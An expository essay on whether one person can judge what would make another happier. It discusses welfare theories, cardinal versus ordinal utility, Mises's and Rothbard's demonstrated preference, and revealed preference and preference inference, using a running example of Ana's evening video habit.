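# Judging what would make another person happier, and inferring human preferences from behaviour

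## What it means to judge another person's happiness

Parents, doctors, legislators and friends regularly make decisions for other people based on what they think would be good for them. The good they are trying to promote is usually called welfare or well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about how much one person can know about another's welfare, and some doubt that such judgements deserve any authority. Ludwig von Mises, a leading economist of the Austrian school, held that no one is qualified to say what would make another person happier.

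People who disagree about another person's happiness are often answering different questions. One may be asking what the person will choose, another what would make the person better off, and another whether the person's gain is larger than someone else's. A shopkeeper may know that a regular customer will buy cigarettes on Friday, but that doesn't mean he knows whether the cigarettes do the customer any good. If two people want his last packet, it also doesn't mean he knows which of them would lose more by going without.

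### Ana, Ben and the ticket

We will use one example throughout. Ana opens a video app on eight evenings out of ten, though she says she wants to practise the guitar. An assistant, human or software, must decide what to suggest to her tonight. There is also one spare theatre ticket, which could go to Ana or Ben. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi's entry in the New Palgrave dictionary of economics, opens with a similar choice about which friend should get a spare seat at a Mozart concert.

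Ana opens the video app eight evenings in ten, which makes her easy to predict, but we can't tell from this whether the app is good for her. She may enjoy the videos and mention the guitar because it sounds better. She may pick up the phone without thinking and regret it by bedtime. Or she may come home too tired to practise, and the videos are the best use of the hour she has. Her record would look the same in each case, but the right suggestion would be different.

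Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this gap formally in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a media platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may wish the host would move the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a deliberate side, which wants to watch for a while but then gets nothing more from it.

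In an invented example, each item is worth 2 to Ana's deliberate side while she still wants to watch and 0 afterwards, and each takes time she could have spent on something else worth 1. On Monday she wants ten items but watches nine more on impulse, so her net gain is 10 × 2 − 19 × 1 = 1. On Tuesday she wants nineteen and stops at nineteen, so her net gain is 19 × 2 − 19 × 1 = 19. The platform records the same session length on both evenings.

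The model fits Ana only partly. It assumes that the deliberate side decides whether to open the app, so it explains why her sessions run too long better than why she uses the app eight evenings out of ten. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a substantive view about welfare that behaviour alone does not establish.

People's choices can be a poor guide to their welfare even when their self-control doesn't fail. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students and real money at stake. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to stop using the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Yet current users would on average have paid $24 for all the participating students at their university, including themselves, to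 stop for the same four weeks. The two answers are consistent because being the only one to miss out is worse than being without the app when nobody else is using it. An observer who saw only how students used the app each day would have predicted that use correctly but would have been wrong to infer that the average user was glad the app existed.

The number of students in this position is less clear. By the payment measure, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it. The two questions differ slightly, and students are not typical of all users.

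The ticket raises a different kind of difficulty. The assistant may know that Ana and Ben would each rather go to the theatre than stay at home, and even that each would be better off for going, but still not know which of them would gain more.

These questions now arise on a large scale for machines that learn from choices. A recommender system can aim at what users choose or at what makes them better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) traces the question of which it should aim at back to welfare economics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds the complication that an AI system can shape the preferences it then observes, a problem the shopkeeper hardly has.

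### What welfare consists in

Whether the guitar would make Ana better off depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. These theories differ over who is well placed to judge, though less neatly than one might expect.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought the value of an experience depended mainly on how long it lasted and how intense it was. On this account, Ana knows best how an evening feels while it lasts, but she has no special authority on what will feel good next week or which of her habits is making her miserable. A friend with a good memory might be better at answering those questions, because they are about cause and effect.

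The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her actually doing any of it. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. A hedonist can reply that the refusal rests on a belief that is useful rather than true. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so they benefit from believing that novels and friendships matter in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a stand-off, which seems fair.

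Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Even on this account, someone has to decide which of Ana's desires count, because she wants to open the app at nine o'clock and also wants to be someone who plays the guitar. If only her desire of the moment counts, she is better off opening the app on most evenings. If every desire over a lifetime counts according to its strength, the theory implies that addiction can be a benefit. Derek Parfit imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving each morning, which the addict can always satisfy. Added together, those satisfied cravings would make the addict's life go better.

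One repair gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, which probably favours the guitar. Even these desires can rest on ignorance. A young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood gets the chance to work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life and chooses to remain a monk. Some theorists therefore judge a person's good by what that person would want with full information, so an outsider who knows about gardening can claim to know better than the monk what is good for him. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving people something they would want if informed, but do not want now, satisfies none of their actual desires.

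A theory can define welfare in terms of a person's own wants without letting that person decide what makes their life go well. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that only theories that tie welfare to satisfaction with life as a whole leave that decision to the individual. He considers such a theory the same as a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life overall.

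On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Such lists commonly include knowledge and friendship, and a theorist might add mastery of an instrument. Ana has no special authority on what is good for her, so she may be wrong about it while someone else with sound judgement about what is worth having is right. Critics call this élitist. One answer is a hybrid theory, on which playing the guitar benefits Ana only if she also enjoys or wants it. Another is to add autonomy, or control over one's own life, to the list, so that pushing her towards the guitar is bad for her in one respect even if the guitar is good for her.

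None of these theories by itself justifies interference. One can believe that Ana is wasting her evenings and also that nobody may stop her. Knowing what is good for her does not settle whether an observer may act on it, so people can reject paternalism without claiming that everyone is the best judge of their own welfare.

An experiment close to Ana's situation shows how much the choice of account can change a verdict. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 study of about 2,000 American adults. The researchers gave some of them a tool for setting daily time limits on social media and other apps, with the limits taking effect the next day. Of those with the tool, 89% used it, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. Using an economic model based on these and other results, the researchers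 estimated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

Someone who identifies Ana's good with the plans she makes in advance will see this as a real loss, which Allcott and colleagues put at roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks, under simplifying assumptions. A hedonist will see a smaller loss, because the time limits raised an overall index of subjective well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A separate group that the researchers paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction. The participants were not representative of American adults, and the surveys covered six weeks of reduced use at most, so the hedonist's verdict could change with a longer trial. An objective list theorist would want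 to know what people did with the free time. The researchers stress that people can overuse a product and still get substantial value from it, so Ana may be better off giving up two of her eight evenings but not all eight.

### Order and amount

An ordinal scale gives only the order of options, for example that Ana would rather go to the theatre than watch videos, and would rather watch videos than fill in her tax return. A cardinal scale also gives the relative sizes of the differences, such as whether the gap between videos and the tax return is larger than the gap between the theatre and videos.

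| Ana's evening | Place in her ranking | Numbering A | Numbering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 1st | 3 | 100 |
| Video app | 2nd | 2 | 2 |
| Tax return | 3rd | 1 | 1 |

A and B are the same ordinal scale, because both put the theatre first and the tax return last. Any other numbers in that order would do equally well. But A and B are different cardinal scales. The step from videos to the theatre is as large as the step from the tax return to videos under A, but 98 times as large under B. Only the zero point and the unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Replacing every number *u* with *a* + *bu*, where *b* is greater than zero, leaves the ratios between differences unchanged.

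That freedom prevents us from comparing Ana with Ben. Suppose the theatre adds 10 points on Ana's cardinal scale and 4 on Ben's. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by five, nothing about Ben changes, but his gain becomes 20. Even if both scales are valid, we can't use them to decide who should have the ticket unless they share a common unit.

People can judge how much they prefer one situation to another, as well as rank them. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng compares your present situation with the same situation plus the bite of a harmless ant, and with being thrown into a pool of boiling water. Everyone ranks them in that order and can tell that the step from the ant to the boiling water is vastly larger than the step from nothing to the ant. Ng adds that most people would agree that your aversion to the boiling water is at least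 a hundred times as strong as his own aversion to the ant. The example shows that it makes sense to talk about amounts, but it helps little with a theatre ticket, where the gains may be close. Ng concedes that precise measurement in such cases may be difficult.

Film ratings suggest that success at predicting how much someone will like a film can differ from success at predicting which of two films they will like more. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared 551 guesses that members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, made about films they had not seen with the ratings they later gave. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on many members' ratings. Members correctly predicted which of two films they would rate higher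 72% of the time, and the trained recommenders did so 64% to 67% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant.

An outsider with enough data may thus come close to a person's ranking and still do worse at predicting how much they will like a particular thing. This evidence is limited, because a star rating is not the same as welfare, and using a correlation assumes that the steps between stars are equal, and so that the scale is cardinal. Only about 2% of members' guesses led to a rating the study could use, and those ratings came from people who had gone on to watch the film.

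Bentham wanted to add up pleasures and subtract pains, and until the 1930s economists commonly used "utility" to mean a kind of satisfaction that a person could have more or less of. But because pleasure is inside people's heads, it is hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, a doubt that W. S. Jevons raised in 1871 and Lionel Robbins pressed in the 1930s. Economists also found that they could do much of their work without it. To work out how much bread a household will buy at each price, they need only the household's ranking of different baskets of goods, and any numbers that preserve the ranking give the same answer. Since then, most economists who say that one option has more utility than another have meant only that the person prefers it. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), Ng granted that this change had made economics more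 objective, but complained that his colleagues had gone on to reject amounts of utility even for problems that cannot be solved without them.

Rankings are enough for one kind of judgement about welfare. Under what economists call the Pareto principle, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, whatever the size of the gain. Giving Ana the spare ticket instead of leaving it in a drawer is an improvement in this sense. But Ng points out that most public decisions don't meet this standard, because some people gain and others lose. The same is true of taking the ticket from Ana and giving it to Ben, and an assistant that knew both their rankings perfectly still could not tell whether this was an improvement.

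## The argument of Mises and Rothbard

Mises denied that anyone but Ana is qualified to say what would make her happier, even when nobody has to choose between her and Ben for the ticket. He gave the argument in *Human Action* (1949), a treatise that builds economics on "praxeology", his name for the general theory of human action. A praxeologist starts from the fact that people act for purposes and deduces the rest without experiments, much as a mathematician would. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who adopted this method, added the rule that economists may attribute to people only the preferences that their actions show.

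### From uneasiness to a limit on outside judgement

Mises counts any purposeful behaviour as action, including sitting still when one could have got up. In his first chapter, he argues from this definition to the conclusion about other people's happiness in roughly five steps.

1. People act because something about their situation makes them uneasy, they can imagine a situation that would suit them better, and they expect that acting will help. A perfectly contented person would do nothing.
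2. The ultimate aim of every action is therefore to satisfy some desire of the person who acts.
3. We may call this aim "happiness", but the word is purely formal. "Happier" describes whatever state the person is trying to reach and tells us nothing about what that state is like.
4. What makes a person more or less uneasy depends on that person's own valuations, which differ from other people's and change over time. There is no other standard of greater or lesser satisfaction.
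5. Nobody can substitute his own valuations for those of the person acting, so nobody is qualified to declare what would make another person happier.

"Happier" in this sense covers almost everything people pursue. As Mises uses the word, people who suffer more from their neighbours' troubles than from their own are seeking happiness, and so are ascetics who give up comfort for their convictions. He accepts that this makes "man's only aim is happiness" a tautology, a statement that is true because of what its words mean.

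According to Mises, a person who criticises someone else's aims is either saying what he would aim at in that person's place or, "in dictatorial arrogance", saying what condition of that person would suit the critic himself. If a friend tells Ana that she would be happier playing the guitar, then on this view he is either imagining himself in her place or saying how he wants her to live.

The friend might answer that the guitar was Ana's own idea. Mises rejects this kind of answer in a later chapter, because yesterday's plan is no more objective a standard for judging today's action than any other idea. He therefore sides with Ana's choice to open the app tonight over her resolution last week to practise. Kleinberg and colleagues take the opposite view and treat the preferences of a person's deliberate side as the person's actual ones.

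People can still be wrong about means. Mises gives the example of doctors who treated cancer a century earlier with methods their successors reject. Those doctors acted rationally but used the wrong treatment. Similarly, if Ana watches videos to help her sleep, anyone who knows about sleep may tell her that the videos won't help.

This concession also applies to Ana's evening of videos. If the ultimate end of every action is to relieve some uneasiness, the videos are a means to that end, and they can fail as the old cancer treatments did. Someone who tells Ana that the videos will leave her more restless than before accepts her end and predicts that, by her own standard, she won't achieve it. None of the five steps rules out such a prediction, and neither of Mises's two possibilities describes the person who makes it.

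### Demonstrated preference

*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (Rothbard, 1956) turned the idea that action expresses valuation into a method for inferring preferences. If a man spends an hour at a concert when he could have gone to a film, we can deduce that he ranked the concert higher. If he spends five dollars on a shirt, he preferred the shirt to any other use of the money. Rothbard called this demonstrated preference. When Ana opens the app tonight, she demonstrates that she ranks it above the guitar at that moment, but not how she will rank them tomorrow.

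This restriction to the moment of choice separates demonstrated preference from revealed preference, the approach of the American economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson wanted to map a person's ranking from a series of choices. To combine what Ana chose on Monday with what she chose on Wednesday, he had to assume that her ranking had stayed the same. Rothbard objected that we have no reason to assume this, because people's rankings can change between choices.

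Samuelson's followers said they assumed only that people are consistent, as rational people would be. Rothbard, following Mises, replied that they had confused consistency with constancy. Consistency means that a person's preferences at one time fit a single ranking. If Ana prefers the theatre to videos and videos to doing her tax return, she should prefer the theatre to doing her tax return. Constancy means keeping the same ranking over time, and it is not irrational to change one's mind.

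If Ana picks the theatre over videos on Monday, videos over the guitar on Tuesday, and the guitar over the theatre on Wednesday, an observer who pools the three choices gets a circular ranking and may conclude that she is irrational. Mises argues in *Human Action* that no two actions of one person happen at the same time, so such choices never belonged to a single ranking and show only that her valuations changed. He gives the example of a speculator who abandons his morning plan when prices move. The man's trades look erratic to someone who hasn't seen the news, although he has been trying to make a profit all day.

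The drawback of this position is that no pattern of choices can be evidence of a mistake, because the observer can always attribute the pattern to a change of mind. For the same reason, no pattern can show that a preference is stable. Rothbard accepted the second consequence. He quotes Charles Kennedy, an economist who used revealed preference, as conceding that no respectable science would accept the assumption of stable preferences for a moment. Kennedy kept the assumption because utility theory would be useless without it. Rothbard called this abandoning truth for "a spurious usefulness".

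Rothbard thought that asking people directly was no better. He considered it absurd to give consumers a questionnaire about which bundle of goods they would prefer, because their rankings may change after they answer, they value things differently when talking about them than when choosing, and they may lie. Mises likewise held that behaviour counts, not talk of plans that are never carried out. On this rule, an economist learns nothing about how Ana ranks practising the guitar from her remark that she wants to do it, but learns something from each evening she spends on the app.

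### Does the argument say anything?

If action always shows preference, the claim that people do what they prefer may be empty. Alan Sweezy, an economist who criticised Mises in the 1930s, made this charge against Irving Fisher's sentence "Each individual acts as he desires." Sweezy argued that we find out what someone desires only by seeing what he does, so the sentence reduces to "each individual acts as he acts".

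Rothbard answered that we learn something from Fisher's sentence about what kind of thing a person is. People act on desires, whereas stones and planets move without any. Once we know this, we can infer a particular desire from a particular act. He also thought Sweezy was wrong to borrow a test from physics, where a law has content only if an experiment could refute it. In his view, physicists have to guess at their laws, but economists already know their starting point for certain because they themselves act. Mises was less troubled by the charge, and wrote in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962) that whether praxeology is "merely" tautological is of only verbal interest.

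Rothbard's answer works for the general claim that people act for purposes, which does distinguish Ana reaching for her phone from Ana sneezing. It is much weaker for particular desires, because the same act can serve many purposes. *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis* (Megger, 2024) cites Bryan Caplan's objection that two people who sign a contract may be showing that they accept its terms, or only that they like writing their names. Megger's own example is a baptism, which to someone who knows nothing of Christianity is an incomprehensible pouring of water on a child's head.

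Rothbard's defenders accept the point. In *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, Fegley and Israel (2024) imagine that Murray offers Paul an apple or a pear and Paul takes the pear. Paul may like pears better, or he may want Murray to believe that he does. We know for certain only that Paul expected more from taking the pear than from taking the apple, which is uncomfortably close to Sweezy's version of the sentence. The useful conclusion, that Paul likes pears, is an interpretation that could be wrong.

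Rothbard wrote that it is immaterial to economics whether a man picks one thing because he strongly prefers it or because he tossed a coin. This notion of preference may be good enough for explaining prices, since a shop sells the same shirt either way, but it is a poor basis for saying that the man's life goes better with the shirt.

### Who sets the standard

Mises and Rothbard do not distinguish between four claims that need separate support. The first is that Ana's own valuations are the standard of what makes her happier, and the second is that nobody else can find out what would meet that standard. Rothbard adds that there is no unit for measuring her satisfaction, and that only her actions are evidence of what she prefers.

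If "happier" just means "in a state she prefers", as it does in Mises's formal sense, then the authority claim follows, because only her own preferences determine what makes her happier. But people who worry about Ana's evenings are usually asking how well her life is going for her. To answer that question, Mises would have to add that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants at the moment she acts. This is a desire theory that doesn't filter out ignorant or impulsive desires. Hedonists, objective list theorists and most desire theorists reject it.

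Praxeology can't supply the missing premise, because Mises describes it as a science of means that takes people's ultimate ends as given and doesn't judge them. An economist can reasonably work within that limit, but it doesn't settle whether a doctor or a friend may judge those ends. Yet within a few lines Mises moves from the neutrality of his science to the statement that no man is qualified to say what would make another happier. Mises himself does not treat all valuations alike. He writes that emotions "disarrange valuations", so that a man in a passion finds his goal more desirable, and what he must give up for it less burdensome, than he would in cool deliberation. It is hard to see how passion could disarrange his valuations unless the cool ones had better standing.

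In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Rothbard points out a related gap, a hidden moral assumption in the political version of the argument. Some utilitarians held that the state must not dictate to people because all values are arbitrary, and so no one has a right to impose his own. But if every end is arbitrary, so is the end of leaving other people alone, and the utilitarian has no argument against a man who ranks imposing his values above everything else.

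Rothbard's own reply to the would-be dictator is that force cannot make anyone moral. A man in prison isn't virtuous for staying out of saloons, because he has no choice. This may work against a ruler who wants to improve Jones's character, but not against one who wants to protect Jones's liver, which benefits from abstinence whether or not he chose it. For that case Rothbard would have to rely on the libertarian view that coercion is itself wrong, which he mentions in passing and leaves to ethics.

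### What other people can find out

A person can have the authority to set a standard without being the only one who can tell what meets it. The host of a party decides who is on the guest list, but a doorman who has read the list can tell whether a visitor is on it. To infer other people's ignorance from Ana's authority, Mises would need to show that her valuations are hidden from them, but he did not believe that they are completely hidden.

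Mises called the study of what other people value "thymology", to distinguish it from experimental psychology. As Megger summarises the account in *Theory and History*, the method is to work out what an action meant to the person who did it. A historian who wants to know why Henry VIII renounced obedience to the Pope looks at the king's situation, his character and what he could have hoped to gain from a second marriage. The historian has to assume that Henry's mind worked broadly like his own, with beliefs, desires and a choice of means. The conclusion is never certain, but more evidence can make it more plausible.

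In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, Mises applies the same method to the future. We use what we know of a man's past behaviour to construct a scheme that we call his character. We assume it won't change without some special reason, and try to work out how he would react to different circumstances. Mises admits that such conclusions are "rather shaky" compared with an engineer's confidence that a ten-ton truck won't bring down the George Washington Bridge. But he also says nobody could act among other people without them. Small children rely on them, and so do entrepreneurs, who have to anticipate what consumers will want. He praises the entrepreneurs who do this better than average.

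Thymology thus depends on something very like the constancy that Rothbard would not let Samuelson assume. The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. Rothbard wanted theorems, and an assumption that is sometimes false would undermine them. Someone choosing a suggestion for Ana wants a good guess about tonight, and her record of eight evenings out of ten is the sort of past behaviour from which Mises would construct a character.

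It also gives the critic a third possibility, besides imagining himself in another person's place or telling her how he would like her to live. A friend who has known Ana for years can say, from what he has seen of her, what she would find satisfying by her own standard. He may be mistaken, and his own tastes may influence his judgement, but that is a question of accuracy, which experiments on projection can help to answer.

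Ana is also forecasting when she decides at noon how to spend the evening, because she has to guess what she will enjoy after a day's work. Mises writes that even an isolated person acts on assumptions about what he will value later, guided by an image of his own character, and that nobody can predict his own future actions, or other people's, with the assurance of the natural sciences. Ana's advantage over other people is large, but it is one of degree. She has far more evidence about herself than they do, as the MovieLens members had when they predicted their own ratings better than the site did.

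Mises treats people's ignorance of one another as a limit on what anyone has been able to learn so far. He says that we don't know how external events produce particular ideas and decisions in a particular mind, or how we could find out. If people acquired this knowledge, he says, they could operate one another's wills as an engineer operates a machine, and human conditions would be "essentially altered". A limit that new knowledge could remove does not follow from the concept of action, so the claim that people are ignorant of one another needs its own evidence.

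### Whether satisfaction has a unit

Rothbard held that measuring anything requires a fixed unit, and that a unit everyone can agree on must refer to something extended in space. He argued that satisfaction has no unit because it is an intensity. Defenders of measurement replied that people could once only feel heat but can now measure it with a thermometer. Rothbard answered that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, not the feeling of warmth, which is why two people can disagree about whether a room is cold.

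Rothbard thought that choices can't measure satisfaction because they show only the order of a person's preferences. Lionel Robbins had said that he could also judge the differences between his preferences, since he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Rothbard thought that such judgements might interest a psychologist but that no act of choice reveals them. A buyer can reveal what he would pay, say $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings. This puts the paintings and various sums of money in a single ranking, but it still shows only their order. We can't read the $7,980 difference between the Holbein and the Munnings as an amount of satisfaction.

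The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proposed a way round this, using choices between gambles. Ana ranks the theatre above videos, and videos above her tax return. We offer her either an evening of videos or a coin toss between the theatre and the tax return. If we give the theatre the number 1 and the tax return 0, the toss is worth 0.5. If she takes the videos, they must be worth more than 0.5 to her, so the step from the tax return to the videos is larger than the step from the videos to the theatre. We can then raise the chance of the theatre until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at 80%, the videos are worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This gives a cardinal scale based entirely on her preferences.

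Rothbard had several objections. The procedure requires a series of choices, and her ranking may change between them. It relies on a point of indifference, but no action can show indifference, because acting means choosing one thing over another. It applies numerical probabilities to single events, which he thought made sense only for large classes of similar events such as lottery draws. It also fails if she likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake, as the method's supporters admitted.

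The last objection is a practical difficulty for anyone using the method. The objections about changing rankings and indifference should convince only someone who already believes that an economist may use nothing except what a single act demonstrates. The measurement claim therefore doesn't follow from the account of action alone. Even if it is true, it matters little for the choice between Ana's app and her guitar, where we need only know which would make her happier. It matters more for the ticket, and Rothbard used the lack of a unit to reject comparisons between people.

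### Whether only action counts

Megger, drawing on an earlier critic, Michal Kvasnička, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the demonstration claim. On the strong version, people have only the preferences they act on. On the weak version, they may have others, but economic theory must ignore them.

In 1977, Robert Nozick gave a good reason to reject the strong version. Austrian economists define the cost of an action as the best alternative the person gave up. If Ana watched videos when she could have gone to the theatre or played the guitar, the cost of the videos is whichever of the other two she would have ranked higher. None of her actions shows which it was, so Austrians can use their own concept of cost only if she has preferences that she never acts on. Kvasnička adds that a thief can rob someone who does nothing at all. On the strong version, the theft frustrates no preference,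 because the victim has not demonstrated one by acting.

The usual argument for the weak version is that we know demonstrated preferences for certain and can only speculate about the rest. Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, asks how economists could know that unfulfilled wishes exist. Megger replies that on Austrian principles nobody knows for certain what another person's action meant either. An action is usually better evidence than a remark, because the person gives something up to act. This is a good reason to give actions more weight than answers to a questionnaire, but it doesn't justify ignoring the answers.

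Ignoring everything except action also has odd results when people have no way to act on what they want. Megger describes neighbours who heat their houses by burning rubbish. Each would pay a little more for cleaner heating if the others did the same, but none expects the others to change, and persuading them would not be worthwhile. On the weak version, these people apparently do not value clean air enough to pursue it. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study were in a similar position, since outside the experiment they could demonstrate only a preference for using TikTok every day.

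Megger ends with a more modest reading, that only the preferences people act on affect the economy. This seems right, and it explains why an economist studying prices would concentrate on those preferences. But as Megger says, this reading is too weak to support Rothbard's conclusions about welfare.

### Protecting people from their own consumption

Mises had another argument against acting on one's view of someone else's good, and it doesn't depend on any of the four claims. In a later chapter of *Human Action*, *The Government and the Market*, he discusses planners who want to direct production towards people's "true" needs. He criticizes Harold Laski, a former chairman of the British Labour Party, who wanted savings to go into housing rather than cinemas. Mises says it doesn't matter whether houses are more important than films, because consumers had chosen differently and Laski wanted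 to replace their will with his own.

He then turns to drugs. He grants that opium and morphine are dangerous and habit-forming, but objects to the principle that government should protect people from their own foolishness. He does not argue that no one can judge whether an addict would be happier without drugs. Anyone who accepts that principle for opium, he says, has no serious case against banning alcohol and nicotine. Nor is there any reason to protect only the body, since bad books, bad music and above all bad ideas do more harm than drugs. He asserts that every paternal government, ancient or modern, has regimented its subjects' beliefs. Rothbard repeats the argument with the example of rulers who love Bach and consider Mozart immoral, and who therefore have as good a reason to ban Mozart as to ban liquor.

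The argument works against anyone who claims an unlimited right to protect people from their mistakes, but few defenders of drug laws claim that. They can say that the case for intervening depends on how bad the harm is, how likely officials are to be wrong about it and how hard the habit is to break, and opium differs from a bad painting on all three counts. The historical claim is also too sweeping, because many states now restrict opium without restricting concert programmes. A weaker claim may well be true, that officials with power to protect people tend to extend it and to follow their own tastes when they do, but showing this would take a good deal of historical evidence.

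Mises himself says that these questions lie outside the economics of the market. His argument is about governments, which in the end enforce their decisions with police and prisons. It hardly applies to a friend who suggests that Ana play the guitar but doesn't take away her phone.

### What "better off" means to Rothbard's defenders

Rothbard believed that demonstrated preference could support some firm conclusions about welfare. He argued that people who freely make an exchange show that they both prefer it, so, under the Pareto principle, the free market always increases what he called social utility. When a government forbids an exchange, somebody demonstrably loses, so he concluded that no act of government can increase social utility.

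Two philosophers, Igor Wysocki and Łukasz Dominiak, challenged both conclusions in 2023 with two cases, which Fegley and Israel describe and reply to. The first looks like a free exchange that makes someone worse off. A blackmailer offers to keep a man's secrets for $1 million. By paying, the man shows that he would rather lose the money than his reputation, but he would have been better off still if the blackmailer had never approached him. The second looks like a violation of someone's rights that makes him better off. A man has a broken fridge in his backyard that he can't be bothered to get rid of. When he sees a thief taking it, he is delighted and lets him go.

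Fegley and Israel reply that when Rothbard calls a person better off, he is comparing the option the person chose with the others available at that moment, as the person expected them to turn out. The blackmailed man gains compared with having his secrets published, but Rothbard's theory doesn't cover whether he is better or worse off than he was last week. They quote Jeffrey Herbener's example of a man at dinner with friends whose conversation becomes more and more objectionable. He complains but stays until the party breaks up. An economist watching him can conclude that he preferred each thing he did to the alternatives, but not that he went home happier than he arrived.

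They say that the fridge owner's inaction might show only that he was afraid of the thief, or too comfortable to get up. If he really did welcome the removal, then nobody violated his rights. The point about inaction is fair, but a purchase can have hidden motives too, as their own story of Paul and the pear shows.

Comparing a choice with the other available options also leads to a conclusion that Rothbard's defenders reject. A traveller who hands her purse to a highwayman prefers losing the money to losing her life, and Megger finds it hard to deny that she demonstrates this preference. By the test that Fegley and Israel apply to the blackmailed man, she too is better off for paying. Fegley and Israel say she is worse off, because she is paying for something that is already rightfully hers, whereas the blackmailer has a right to gossip. This distinction depends entirely on a theory of property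 rights. They accept this and call such a theory the logical prerequisite of welfare economics. Rothbard claimed in 1956 to have reached his conclusions without any ethical judgement, but they say he took the ethics for granted.

By this definition, Ana is better off with the videos whenever she chooses them, even if she regrets the evening by bedtime. Fegley and Israel don't deny that people regret their choices. They mention a drug addict whose relative locks him in a room until he has come off the drug, and who may be grateful afterwards. The relative may have judged the addict's happiness correctly, but Fegley and Israel object that he violated the addict's rights, which he would have done whether his judgement was good or bad.

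## From a choice to a preference

Ana's record shows that she opens the video app on eight evenings out of ten. Anyone who wants to act on her behalf has to work out what she prefers from this. Economists have had a theory for doing so since the 1930s, and computer scientists have developed their own since about 2000. With either theory, an observer can infer preferences from choices after making assumptions about how people choose. But choices that fit one set of assumptions usually fit others too, and different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about what the person wants.

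### Revealed preference

Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could study demand by looking only at what people buy at different prices. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Under his consistency condition, she must not then buy the other basket when she could have afforded the first.

Suppose that in March cinema tickets cost $10 and guitar lessons cost $20. Ana spends $100 on six tickets and two lessons. She could have bought two tickets and four lessons for the same money, so she reveals that she prefers the basket with more cinema. In April tickets cost $5 and lessons cost $30, and she spends $130 on two tickets and four lessons. Her March basket would have cost only $90, so the two choices break the condition. If tickets had cost $20 and lessons $10 in April, her two tickets and four lessons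 would have cost $80 and her March basket $140. Her choices would then have been consistent, because $80 would not have bought the March basket.

Samuelson's condition compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss a circle of three or more. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that covers circles of any length. We start with a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time, and link each basket to the others on the list that the shopper could have afforded when she bought it. If no circle of links includes a step where the basket she passed over was strictly cheaper than the one she bought, then a utility function explains the whole list. This means we can give every possible basket a number so that each basket she bought had the highest number of any she could afford at the time.

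The theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists, but there may be others, and Ana may not have had anything like it in mind. Some lists also pass too easily. If prices stay the same and only Ana's budget grows, any purchases that use up the budget each time will pass the test.

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, found the same gap when they modelled an AI system that recommends options but may misread the menu. If its recommendations contain no circles of a certain kind, some preference ranking explains them. That ranking is generally not unique, so passing this test does not show that the system follows the ranking of the person it serves. Kops and Tsakas need stricter assumptions about how the system interprets menus to check that.

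### Choices made on false beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that we can't define preferences by choices, because people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. He used cases like that of a man who drinks a glass of poison because he believes it is water. The man's choices can pass any test of consistency, even though he doesn't want to drink poison. Someone who knows only what a person chose can't tell from that alone what the person wanted or believed. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier criticised equating choice with preference on related grounds, including that people sometimes choose out of duty rather than choosing what they would like best.

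An economist could correctly reply that the man preferred drinking from that glass to leaving it, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to knock the glass out of his hand. Similarly, Ana may leave the guitar alone because she wrongly believes the neighbours can hear it.

Rawat and Rust (2026) quantify this difficulty in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from a series of choices. The unknowns are the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action will lead to, and her discount factor, which measures how much less she cares about later rewards. With just two situations and two possible actions, Rawat and Rust count 11 unknown numbers, but the observer gets only 2 numbers from behaviour.

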